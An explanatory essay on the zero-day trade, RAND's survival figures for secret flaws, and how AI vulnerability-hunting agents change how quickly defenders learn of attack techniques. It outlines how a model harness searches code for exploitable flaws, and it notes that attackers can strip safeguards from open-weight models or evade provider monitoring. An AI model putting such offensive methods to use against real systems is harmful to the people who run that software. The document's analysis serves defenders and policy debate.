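# How AI attack techniques reach defenders when the trade in zero-day flaws is secret

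## How software flaws are found, sold and fixed

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid, and for which the maker has released no fix, usually because it does not know the flaw exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with the flaw. Spies, police forces, spyware companies and criminals use zero-days to get into phones, servers and office networks, and a trade has grown up since the late 1990s to supply them. The trade depends on secrecy because makers soon fix flaws that are widely known. Defenders (the makers, security companies and the administrators who run the software) therefore often learn of a flaw only after an attack, and may never learn how the attacker found it. That mattered less when finding a flaw usually took a skilled person months of reading code. By 2026 AI models could do much of the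 same search, and anyone with the right model could repeat a method that had worked with that model. How soon such methods reach defenders depends a good deal on what happens to a flaw between its discovery and its repair.

### From a mistake to a working exploit

All large programs contain bugs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs in every thousand lines of code, and a tenth to a hundredth as many after thorough review. At those rates, a thoroughly reviewed program of a million lines still contains 30 to 2,000 bugs. Only some bugs weaken security, and attackers can exploit only some of those, since other code may block the attack.

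To find a flaw by hand, a researcher reads a product's code, and the code it relies on, looking for small oddities. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, writes that this requires deep knowledge of the product. The main automated method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see which ones crash it. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzing and manual reading often turn up different flaws, so a defender who only fuzzes may miss some that manual reading would find.

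To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Developers usually start with a proof of concept, which shows that the attack works in one case on one version. To sell it to a government, they have to make it work across versions and configurations, and some test each combination about a thousand times. RAND examined the records of a private group of exploit developers, covering more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The median time from finding a usable flaw to finishing an exploit was 22 days. The developers finished 71 percent of the exploits within a month, but one took 955 days.

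DeSombre Bernsen, who interviewed about thirty people from the trade and from government, gives a much longer estimate of six to eighteen months of full-time work for an exploit against a widely used product. The two figures are closer than they look, because RAND counts only the time after the developer has found the flaw, while the longer figure appears to include the search. Products had also become harder to break by 2025, and an attacker now often needs a chain of several exploits, each opening the way for the next. If the search accounts for most of the difference, it was the slowest part of the job. Few people could do it well; Ablon and Bogart put the top tier of researchers at between 300 and 3,000.

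Many finished exploits then sit unused. One development group told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits were waiting for a customer. Developers also keep lists of flaws they cannot yet exploit and go back to them when the software's maker releases a new version.

### Bounties, brokers and criminals

Someone who finds a flaw has three places to take it. The software's maker may pay a bounty for it, directly or through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and will then normally write a fix. Some security companies also buy flaws to warn their own subscribers, and then generally pass them on to the maker. Ablon and Bogart call this the white market.

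The gray market serves governments, militaries and defence contractors. Software makers learn late or never about the flaws sold there. Sellers often go through an exploit broker, a company or individual who buys flaws or exploits from researchers and resells them. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026), in *Mythical Beasts*, found that a single sale can pass through a chain of brokers before it reaches the final buyer. Spyware is also sold through such chains. In 2021 Bangladesh bought surveillance technology that had gone from a reseller for the Intellexa spyware consortium to a Swiss broker operating out of the British Virgin Islands. The chains exist partly because buyers are hard to find. According to DeSombre Bernsen, a seller needs an existing government contract or a personal contact with the right official. Each middleman adds a mark-up, the buyer often does not know who produced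 the exploit, and the producer does not know how many governments have bought it.

In 2017, by contrast, exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they preferred to sell directly, and a former broker said there was no money or future in brokering. The later studies suggest that brokers survived, at least for sellers without government connections. All of this evidence comes from interviews in a secretive business, so nobody can say what share of sales goes through brokers.

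The black market sells flaws to criminals, and generally no one tells the software's maker. This market matters less for zero-days than its reputation suggests. SiliconANGLE (2017), reporting on the RAND study, noted that only a very small part of it deals in zero-days and that criminals mostly rely on flaws that are already public. An attacker with no particular target can usually find a victim who has not installed last year's fixes.

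Government buyers generally insist on exclusivity because an exploit is perishable. Lidestri and Crowe, of the Naval Postgraduate School, explain that once a victim detects an exploit, a fix normally follows quickly and the exploit stops working. It can also become useless before it is ever used if somebody else discovers the flaw. Each additional holder increases the chance that careless use will reveal it. Spy agencies face a further risk, since investigators who find two parties using the same exploit may blame the wrong one.

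Buyers can demand exclusivity but have difficulty checking it. Some sellers lease their exploits, typically for about two years, under licences they cannot enforce. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that a broker had resold its work to several parties. When a flaw the buyer thought was private turns up elsewhere, the buyer has only the seller's word that another researcher found it independently. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure they hold a unique capability. They do buy silence about both the flaw and how it was found. A government may later decide to tell the software's maker, in some countries through a formal review called an equities process, but the sale does not oblige it to.

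### The fix, and the wait for people to install it

If a finder reports a flaw, the maker has to confirm it, then write, test and release a fix. The parties usually keep the flaw secret in the meantime (an embargo), but many finders set a disclosure window, after which they will publish whether or not the fix is ready. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic handles the flaws its models find. Professional reviewers check the most serious reports before the company sends them out, and the company publishes the details no later than 135 days after the report. As of April 2026, makers had fully fixed fewer than one percent of the potential flaws that Anthropic's new model had found.

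A fix protects only those who install it. Attackers also learn from its release that the flaw exists, and the zero-day becomes an N-day, a flaw that is public but still unpatched on many machines. Ablon and Bogart point out that attackers need zero-days mainly against organisations that keep their software up to date.

A flaw can also stop being secret without any report to the maker. Of the 207 flaws in RAND's records, outsiders had disclosed 69 along with a security fix by 2016. Another 6 had appeared on mailing lists, in blogs or in books, sometimes because a programmer described an ordinary bug without seeing the security problem. Programmers had removed 21 by accident while rewriting code, which left older versions vulnerable. Another 13 were in products that their makers no longer maintained, so they would never be fixed.

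### Who used zero-days in 2025

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Its definition is narrower than the usual one because it includes a flaw only if someone used it maliciously before a fix was public. The 2025 count therefore leaves out exploits that people held but did not use that year.

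In 2025, Google's analysts attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, the companies that sell spyware to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking. Groups linked to China led the state groups with at least 10, twice their 2024 figure, while Google attributed none to North Korea, down from five. Criminals seeking money accounted for 9, up from 5. Of the 90 flaws, 43 were in products that businesses use, and 21 of those were in security and networking equipment.

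The count of 90 is a minimum because it includes only flaws that someone detected and disclosed, all of which now have fixes. It would not include a zero-day that a government used in 2025 without being caught. Most routers and security appliances cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder, and Charrier and colleagues think their figures for such devices are probably too low. They also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding their work in web browsers.

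### How an AI agent looks for flaws

Carlini and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow. They put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and give the model, Claude Mythos Preview, a short instruction that amounts to asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code and guesses where it might fail. It then runs the program to test the guess, adding its own debugging checks where useful, and revises and repeats. It finally reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a proof of concept and the steps to reproduce it.

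Several additions make this work at scale. Before the search starts, the model rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A list of constants gets a 1, and code that processes data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then search in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. They work on different files so that they don't all find the same flaw. Another copy then reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and serious enough to matter. An ordinary testing tool can automatically confirm errors in how a program handles memory, which makes wrong guesses easy to discard.

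A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Human reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

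The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, tests its findings and lets it try again. Anyone trying to copy a result needs to know how much of it came from the model and how much from the harness. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the model matters more. The company had set an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic re-ran the experiment with the newer Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Microsoft emphasises the harness. In May 2026 it wrote of its own, MDASH: "The model is one input. The system is the product." MDASH studies past changes to the code to work out where attackers might get in, sends specialised agents along the likely paths, and has further agents argue for and against each finding. Both companies can be right,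 because improving either the model or the harness improves the results.

### Flaws, techniques and tools

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google found the exploit, reported the flaw to the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

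The flaw and the technique for finding it are two of the things that can pass from attackers to defenders in that case. The flaw is a single mistake in a popular administration tool. Once the maker fixes it and users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit it there, but other flaws of its kind remain. This one came from a faulty assumption in the program's logic, and fuzzers and older scanners tend to miss such errors because nothing crashes. A language model can notice them by reading what the developer meant the code to do and looking for exceptions that contradict it. Defenders who learn to search this way can find flaws the criminals never used.

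The tool is the model or harness that applies the technique. Google also saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for an AI coding assistant, built from more than 85,000 flaws that the Chinese bounty platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on steers the model to examine code as an experienced researcher would. An attacker or a defender who installs it gets much of the benefit of those cases without studying them.

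Catching an exploit exposes the flaw but reveals much less about the technique or the tool. Google's analysts inferred from the style of the criminals' code, which had long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, that AI had helped. They did not think the criminals had used Gemini, Google's own model, and they identified no other. If the criminals had cleaned up the code, the analysts would have had less evidence.

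### The lag

The lag is the time from an attacker's first private use of a flaw or technique to working protection for defenders. It has three parts:

lag = exposure + tooling + repair

Exposure runs from the first private use of a technique until a defender learns of it. Tooling is the time defenders then need to turn that knowledge into something they can use widely, such as a scanner, a detection rule or a harness of their own. Repair is the time needed to confirm the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them.

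For a single flaw, exposure often takes the most time, while tooling can take almost none because a good report is all the maker needs. In 2025 extortionists used a zero-day to break into customers' installations of Oracle's business software. Charrier and colleagues date the exploitation to 9 August at the latest, with suspicious activity from 10 July. Google began tracking the extortion emails in late September, so exposure lasted roughly seven to eleven weeks, and repair took further time.

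The balance shifts for a technique. Defenders may have to build or obtain a comparable tool, run it over their own code, and then deal with everything it finds. Anthropic's backlog in April 2026 shows how long that last step can take. The parts can also overlap. A defender who already has an equally good model may need no time for tooling, and may find the flaw before the attacker's use of it is discovered.

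Exposure is the hardest part to measure because attackers have every reason to hide the event that starts it. The dates in Google's review come from attackers who got caught. The others have to be studied indirectly, through how long secret flaws have survived in private hands and how often a second party has found the same one.

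## Four views on how long the lag will last

Outsiders can see very little of the exposure period, so people who work in software security argue about it from indirect evidence such as exploit prices, crowded bug trackers and the abilities of new AI models. They hold roughly four positions, though some writers hold parts of two. Nearly all of them accept that AI has made many flaws easy to find. They disagree about whether those include the flaws attackers most want, and about which part of the lag (exposure, tooling or repair) will take longest from now on. Several sell a product or service of the kind they recommend.

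### Secrecy still protects the flaws that matter

Ondrej Vlcek makes this case in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 essay for AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He notes that asking a strong model to find a flaw costs pennies, yet brokers pay up to $9 million for a chain of exploits that takes over a modern smartphone without its owner doing anything. In 2016 the top price was $1.5 million. If AI had turned flaw-finding into a commodity, Vlcek argues, the new supply should have pushed prices down.

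His explanation is that a flaw is valuable only while others don't have it. If one user can find a flaw with a simple prompt to a public model, anyone else can too, so defenders deal with it within days and nobody pays much for it. Vlcek concedes that two kinds of work have lost most of their value: shallow searches, especially in code that nobody had examined closely, and rebuilding exploits for flaws that are already public. He calls the flaws that only one party's tools can find "the tail", and says they gain value as AI makes the rest worthless.

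Vlcek thinks the tail will move rather than run out as models improve, because each new model finds flaws that its predecessors missed and brings others, which nobody could find before, within reach of the best searchers. He points to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where discoveries continue after a decade of continuous automated testing. AISLE's own comparisons also found that different tools run on the same code return lists of flaws that barely overlap. A security team told the company that when it tested several vendors against a harness it had built itself, the vendors found flaws that the harness missed, and the harness found flaws that every vendor missed.

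If Vlcek is right, defenders will still be exposed for long periods to the flaws that attackers save for valuable targets. A defender who searches with the same public model as the attacker will find the same flaws at the same time, which Vlcek calls a tie. To do better, the defender needs a tool that finds flaws the attacker's tool misses. AISLE sells such a tool, and the essay ends by offering readers an audit of their code. But the reasoning predates the company, since RAND's 2017 case for stockpiling also rested on the idea that outsiders seldom find the same flaws.

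The argument depends on that low overlap lasting, and Vlcek gives no figures for it. Two tools can find different flaws because they detect different kinds, or because each has searched only part of the code. In the second case, both would find more of the same flaws if their owners ran longer searches, and exclusivity would shrink as searching got cheaper. The rise in prices is weaker evidence than it seems, since phones becoming harder to break could also have caused it.

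Vlcek's own examples raise another difficulty. He lists some of the most damaging flaws of the past decade or so, including Heartbleed, a simple mistake that sat in OpenSSL for years, and says that none of them was technically spectacular. They were valuable because they were in widely used software and few people knew about them. But a cheap AI search ought to be good at finding simple mistakes in widely used software. The expensive smartphone exploits fit his theory much better than the flaws that did the most harm.

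### AI is ending exclusivity

In *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), Claudia d'Antoine starts from the same idea of value but reaches a different forecast. Her company, Margin Research, works in the exploit trade. She writes that a buyer pays for a zero-day on the assumption that only the buyer and the seller know of it. She thinks AI has undermined that assumption for popular software, even when no one else is known to have found the flaw.

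Many of the best offensive researchers now work for AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models in skills that used to stay inside separate teams. These researchers know the most widely used software best, so it is the most natural training target. Anyone who finds a flaw in such software must therefore assume that rivals, foreign governments and the maker's own security staff are running AI over the same code and will soon find it too.

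D'Antoine calls such a flaw a half-day. It is technically still a zero-day, but AI models scan the software it sits in so heavily that a buyer has to expect it to be short-lived. It is therefore already "halfway to n", on its way to becoming an N-day, before anyone has written an exploit. A half-day is briefly worth as much as any other zero-day, but after that its value can vanish without warning.

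She also describes "historic half-days", which are flaws that somebody disclosed but the maker never fixed, or never fixed in the version a target runs. Buyers still use these despite the higher risk of detection, so they have some practice in judging a flaw that is only partly secret. With modern half-days, they have to make the same judgement much earlier, often before the purchase. They also have to consider that a researcher may have found the flaw with a model that belongs to somebody hostile to them.

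D'Antoine concludes that sellers will have to automate and deliver quickly, and that the lone researcher who perfects one exploit for a huge payment probably no longer has a viable business. Vlcek, however, expects the premium on such work to grow. D'Antoine advises government buyers to work more closely with the wider industry instead of ordering from a small, exclusive pool of suppliers. A firm like hers could profit from that advice.

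Her argument covers heavily scanned software, and Thomas and Erin Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) covers the rest. Thomas Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living. He believes most software stayed safe partly because of good engineering and partly because of "a scarcity of elite attention". Top researchers once learned the dull details of how programs lay out fonts in memory because that knowledge let them break into web browsers, but few of them studied a hospital's printers or a regional bank's routers as closely.

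Ptacek thinks AI agents remove the scarcity because they suit the work so well. A strong model has already absorbed vast amounts of source code and every documented class of flaw. The search is mostly matching those classes against new code and checking whether an attacker could reach the mistake. An agent never gets bored, and it can test its own guesses because an exploit either works or fails.

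Ptacek had imagined equipping agents with elaborate analysis tools, but Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told him that a short script that searched file by file was enough, and that almost all the reports that remained after the model checked them were real. Ptacek sees this as another case of what the AI researcher Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that more data and computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. He predicts that attackers will no longer need to choose their targets carefully and will aim at everything.

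Ptacek reports two objections from veteran researchers he consulted, none of whom disputed the direction of his forecast. One, at a large software company, said that layered defences will keep exploits difficult to build even when flaws are easy to find. Another said that much of what exploit developers know has never been published, so models may not have learned it. Ptacek grants that this leaves room for the most skilled researchers, but replies that most exploit development is not new science and that his own most important finds tended to be the boring ones.

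Ptacek gives good reasons to expect plenty of flaws, but those flaws could still be private. Exclusivity ends only if defenders search the same code and their agents find the same mistakes. Two parties who each make a few runs might well find different flaws, while two who each make thousands would probably find many of the same ones. If no defender is searching, as with an old router whose maker has closed, a flaw may stay exclusive to the attacker however little it cost to find.

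D'Antoine's argument leaves the same gap. She cites a sharp rise in publicly reported flaws but accepts that it does not translate directly into usable exploits. Duplicate reports from AI finders would be a better test.

### Repair is slower than knowledge

Attackers can keep using a flaw for months after it stops being secret, and for people who have to ship and install fixes, that period is the lag that matters. Red Hat, which sells and maintains versions of the Linux operating system for businesses, has made this argument most persistently. Writing for the company, Emily Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed at finding flaws and writing exploits cannot replace a human process based on trust. "Vulnpocalypse" is a nickname for the flood of flaws that AI has found since spring 2026.

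A Spanish article with the same title, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), explains why. The people who confirm a flaw, write the fix and advise operators belong to different organisations, so they must trust each other with details of unfixed flaws. The article's central claim is that machines cannot supply this trust, however fast they run.

Greg Scott, an account manager at Red Hat, describes what customers faced in 2026 after outside researchers published a working attack on Linux on the day Red Hat first heard of it. Red Hat released its first fix five days later, and customers then opened more than 1,300 support cases. Some ran old applications that tend to break when the underlying system changes, and others had teams that would not accept downtime. Scott concludes that "patch everything" is "a broken model" and that organisations should use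 judgement to pick the flaws that threaten them.

In *The Last Hurdle*, another Red Hat employee, fatherlinux (2026), thinks the systems that deliver finished fixes to every machine get the least attention. He bases this on 25 to 30 conversations with customers. Restarting a whole fleet of computers once a quarter is a nuisance, but companies can plan for it. When fixes arrive ten times as often, restarts begin to reduce capacity, and companies that never cared about installing updates without a restart now ask him for it.

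Volunteers who maintain free software describe a similar problem earlier in the chain. Josh Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, writes that finding a flaw used to be about as hard as fixing one, which kept the number of reports manageable. Finding flaws is now easy, but fixing them is still hard. Embargoes make fixing harder, because a developer working in secret cannot use the project's public code repository or automated tests, or ask other volunteers to review the fix. Bressers therefore welcomed a decision by the makers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, to handle reports of low and medium severity in public, like any other bug.

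He and Fox both think repair is the hard part, but she wants to preserve the confidential process and he wants to drop much of it, though he admits that the consequences are guesswork. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy gives a different reason to rely less on embargoes, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He argues that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so embargoes protect users less than they did and projects need to release fixes faster. Users also remain at risk between the publication of a fix and its arrival on their machines. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls this period the patch gap.

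Red Hat has a commercial interest here. Scott's article advertises a paid advisory service, and Millward (2026), in *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*, reports that the company is promoting Lightwell, a project to fix open-source software faster. Bressers's complaint on behalf of unpaid developers is harder to discount as commercially motivated.

Everyone who puts repair first assumes that defenders will hear about the flaw. If Vlcek is right about the tail, the worst flaws never enter the repair queue that Red Hat wants to speed up. Vincent Danen, also of Red Hat, comes close to conceding this in CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap*. He says that if attackers exploit a flaw a week before it becomes public, the patch almost doesn't matter, and the victim depends on other defences to block or slow the attack. Those defences can work against an unreported flaw, so on Danen's account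 good protection can begin before repair.

The other assumption open to challenge is that repair will stay slow, since AI also writes fixes. The people who make this argument say more about slow organisations than about the limits of models. AI may well make writing fixes much faster, but it is harder to see how it would shorten the wait for a hospital to take its systems offline to install them.

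### Access to strong models decides

The remaining view is that AI companies, more than exploit brokers, hold the newest techniques. If models now have most of the skill of finding flaws, the lag depends on who can use the best models and when. People who hold this view disagree sharply about what to do.

Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, begins with the risk attackers take when they use a commercial model. The provider runs the model on its own computers and logs what customers do, so even if an attacker gets past the safeguards, the provider may later discover the misuse and the attacker's targets and methods. Saxe thinks this risk held many attackers back. It also meant that defenders could learn of a new AI attack technique through the provider's logs, without waiting for a victim to notice an attack.

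GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in mid-2026, removed that risk. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Saxe writes that users rated it equal or nearly equal to leading commercial models. An attacker can retrain it to accept any request and run it in private on eight high-end chips. Saxe expects criminals to build a market around such models, in which some sell access and others sell harnesses.

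Meanwhile, he complains, the rules kept defenders away from Claude Mythos Preview, which its maker runs on its own servers and monitors constantly. He wants defenders and the companies that build their tools to get the strongest models as quickly as possible, and he accepts that attackers would sometimes reach those models too.

Under vetted access, a company releases a model only to approved defenders. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) defend the choice on the company's behalf. They argue that AI was improving so fast that other models would soon match Mythos, so trusted defenders should get to search important software first. They say the programme has found more than 10,000 flaws. The programmer Simon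 Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, wrote in April 2026 that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". By late September, Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that similarly capable models had arrived, including Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which they say lacks meaningful safeguards against misuse.

This kind of head start is useful only if the restricted model really is ahead. The security writer Bruce Schneier questioned that in May 2026. He cited a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a model already on general sale was comparable to Mythos, and AISLE's reproduction of Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The AISLE result is weaker evidence, because reproducing a published find is much easier than making it. AISLE's own Vlcek makes the same point about exploits for known flaws. The dispute therefore depends partly on the measured gap between open and closed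 models.

jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, combines the concern about access with the concern about repair. The software developer estimates that a cheaper version of GLM-5.3 can run day and night on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000, and gives defenders about a year before much stronger models become as easy to get. jyn praises Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, but thinks that deploying the fixes will be harder than writing them. A defender can have the best model in the world and still run a power station on software from 2012.

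That is a serious problem for the view that access matters most. Early access shortens tooling time, and exposure time too if defenders find flaws before attackers do, but it does little to speed up repair. Saxe offers one piece of evidence for that view. He says defenders with strong models were fixing the flaws they found much faster than attackers were exploiting new zero-days. He gives no numbers, and such a comparison would miss attackers who have not been caught.

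### Where the four part

Evidence can at least partly settle the following questions, on which the four positions give different answers.

| Question | Secrecy protects the hard finds | Exclusivity is ending | Repair is the slow part | Access to models decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will two parties who search with AI find the same flaw? | Only if it is an easy one | Usually, in heavily scanned software | Often enough that finding is no longer the main obstacle | More often if both have equally strong models |
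| Which part of the lag will last longest? | Exposure | Repair, as exposure shrinks | Repair | Tooling, for defenders without the best models |
| Who holds the newest techniques? | A few teams with specialised tools | AI companies that hired the best exploit developers | It matters little | AI companies, then anyone with a strong open-weight model |
| What would count against the view? | Frequent duplicates among hard finds | Flaws that stay secret for years in heavily scanned code | AI that cuts both fixing and installing to days | Defenders with early access who do no better than the rest |

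## How long secret flaws lasted before AI, and how often they were found twice

How long the exposure period lasts depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find a flaw an attacker is keeping secret. Security researchers argued about that likelihood for more than a decade with very little data. The best figures come from two studies published in 2017, one of a private collection of exploits and the other of public bug trackers. Their headline numbers are far apart, so people on either side of the argument over whether secrecy lasts can cite one.

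All of this evidence dates from before language models could find such flaws, when people read code by hand or ran fuzzers and similar tools. The figures therefore provide a baseline for measuring any effect of AI, but little evidence of how large that effect has been.

### An argument about whether to look at all

In the early 2000s, most security researchers assumed that honest people should find and report flaws before attackers found them. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether this reduced the harm. Reporting a flaw does harm because attackers learn of it from the announcement and attack everyone who is slow to install the fix. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case, the attacker uses it secretly until somebody notices, the maker releases a fix, and the public wave of attacks follows anyway.

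Let p be the chance of rediscovery, meaning that a second party independently finds a flaw someone already knows. A researcher who reports the flaw causes the public damage for certain. One who keeps quiet causes both the private and the public damage, but only with probability p. Reporting is then the better choice only if

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

If the secret attacks would do a third as much damage as the public wave, reporting reduces expected damage only when p is above 75 percent. The less damage the secret attacks do, the closer p must be to 100 percent. Rescorla expected them to do relatively little, because few attackers would know of the flaw and heavy use would soon be noticed. He cited an estimate that such secrets leaked after about a month on average.

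To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that anyone finds a particular flaw during a product's life then can't exceed the share of all its flaws that people find in that time. Nobody knows the total number of flaws, but the pace of discovery gives a clue. If a program has few flaws, new finds should become rarer as people fix the old ones. If the pace stays steady, the program must have a very large number of flaws, and two people are unlikely to find the same one. Rescorla could not rule out a steady pace in his data, so he had no evidence that rediscovery was common enough to justify the effort.

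The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of random order, as Rescorla pointed out. If everyone found flaws in the same order, easiest first, another researcher would soon find a flaw that one had kept secret.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins to count how often more than one person independently found the same flaw. The bulletins for 2002 to 2004 covered 288 flaws and named a finder for 182 of them, sometimes thanking more than one person for the same flaw. Because people thanked together might have worked together, Ozment checked their published reports or wrote to them. He confirmed that 14 of the 182 flaws, or 7.7 percent, had at least two independent finders, and two of those had three.

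This is probably an undercount. Microsoft had no stated policy of thanking everyone, and a second report could arrive only before the company finished the fix. That usually took less than three months, although one of the 14 flaws waited 758 days. The rate of nearly 8 percent is far below the 75 percent in the example above, but the two figures cover different lengths of time. Ozment counted repeats over a few months, while Rescorla's p covers the rest of a product's life, during which the chance of a repeat keeps growing.

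Ozment also gave reasons to doubt that flaws are found in random order. People looking for flaws use the same tools, and the parts of a program that matter for security may be small. When someone describes a new kind of flaw, others look for more of them. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that handle images, after that code became a fashionable target.

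He also did not accept that the supply of flaws was endless. He traced 39 flaws in one version of the OpenBSD operating system back through the history of its code, and his models suggested that 4 to 11 remained undiscovered after thirty months. A later analysis he wrote with Stuart Schechter found that discoveries did tail off, but later and more slowly than these models had suggested.

Neither man had a list of flaws that somebody had found and kept secret. Without one, it is hard to estimate how the risk of a second discovery accumulates over the years.

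### One group's records

Ablon and Bogart obtained such a list from the exploit developers whose 207 flaws were mentioned earlier, a group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection is a reasonable stand-in for what a capable state might hold. BUSBY held back another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive.

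The analysts dated each flaw's birth to the day a BUSBY researcher found it and judged it worth exploiting, and its death, if it had one, to the day an outsider made it public. To find deaths, three analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the rest of the web, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. They counted a flaw as dead if anyone had described the mistake in public, even as an ordinary bug with no mention of security.

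The survival analysis covered 127 of the 207 flaws, those with a known birth date that were either still secret or had been disclosed by outsiders. Ablon and Bogart left out flaws that programmers had removed by accident, flaws in products nobody maintained any more, flaws BUSBY had published itself and flaws whose status was unclear. By the cut-off date of March 2016, outsiders had disclosed 63 of the 127, and the other 64 were still secret.

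### Survival curves and the hazard rate

Averaging the age at death of only the 63 dead flaws would make secrecy look shorter than it was, because the 64 survivors include some of the longest-lived flaws. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They call these cases censored and usually handle them with a survival curve, which shows the share still alive at each age and uses every case for as long as researchers observed it.

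Ablon and Bogart print a yearly table that shows how they calculate the share of flaws still secret. All 127 flaws enter the first year. Within that year, outsiders disclosed 26 of them, and observation of 5 others ended. Counting each of those 5 as half a case leaves 124.5 flaws at risk, so 21 percent were disclosed and 79 percent stayed secret. In the second year, 10 of roughly 92.5 flaws were disclosed, or 11 percent. Multiplying the two survival rates (about 79 and 89 percent) gives 71 percent still secret at the end of year two. After five years, the share is 50 percent.

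A quarter of the flaws had become public after about a year and a half, half after 5.1 years, and an estimated three quarters after 9.5 years. The last figure is shaky because the analysts could follow only three flaws past their ninth year.

A mean lifespan needs the whole curve, including the part that lies beyond the data. Ablon and Bogart filled it in with an exponential model. This rests on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a flaw still secret stops being secret. The exponential model assumes that the hazard never changes, so that the share still secret after t years is

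S(t) = e^(−h × t)

where h is the yearly hazard. Estimating h is simple. The 127 flaws were under observation for about 434 years in total, and 63 of them died, which works out at 0.145 deaths per flaw per year. With a constant hazard, the mean lifespan is 1 divided by h, or 6.9 years. Allowing for the size of the sample, Ablon and Bogart put the mean between 5.4 and 8.8 years.

The mean of almost seven years is well above the median of 5.1 because a minority of flaws last very long. A buyer can't count on seven years of use, since one flaw in four lasts less than eighteen months.

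If the hazard is constant, a flaw that has stayed secret for five years can expect another 6.9 years of secrecy, the same as one found yesterday. The records don't quite fit this. With a hazard of 0.145, 13.5 percent of flaws should stop being secret in their first year, but the table shows 21 percent, with a margin of error from 15 to 29 percent. After that, the rate settles at about 11 percent a year. Ablon and Bogart noticed that the model overestimated survival in the first two years, but they considered the hazard close enough to constant given the wide uncertainty.

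I would expect this pattern if BUSBY's collection mixed easy flaws with hard ones.

If some flaws are easier to find than others, other people would find the easy ones soon, and the rest would last longer. A flaw that has stayed secret for a year or two would then be likely to stay secret for many more. There is too little data to prove this. Ablon and Bogart tested whether a flaw's type, its platform, whether the source code was open, or how an attacker delivers the exploit could predict a long life, and found no statistically significant link.

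### Why the RAND figures seem to disagree

The other well-known figure from the same records is that outsiders find only 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. That is less than half the 13.5 percent that a mean lifetime of 6.9 years implies, and barely a quarter of the first-year loss in the table. The gap comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated their "collision rate", the share of a private stockpile that outsiders have found and disclosed after a given time.

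They imagined an owner who checks a stockpile of secret flaws at regular intervals and discards any that have become public. For each twelve-month window from 2002 on, they calculated the share of the stockpile that became public, then took the median of those shares. The stockpile held 192 flaws in all, including those in abandoned products, those that programmers had removed from newer versions and those of uncertain status. Few flaws in these three groups could be recorded as found by outsiders, but they all count in the total. In a typical year, ordinary secret flaws in maintained software made up only about half of the stockpile. If 13.5 percent of that half becomes public, the whole stockpile loses about 7 percent, which accounts for most of the gap.

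Using the median explains more of the gap. Deaths were concentrated in certain years, and a median gives those years less weight. The effect is clearest over short windows. The median collision rate was 0.87 percent for 90 days, well under a quarter of the yearly figure, and zero for 30 days, although flaws were dying throughout. If the owner never discards any flaws, 40 percent of the collection was dead after fourteen years, or 36 percent without the eight flaws that BUSBY published itself. The gap is also smaller than it looks because a collection holds many older flaws that have already survived the risky first year.

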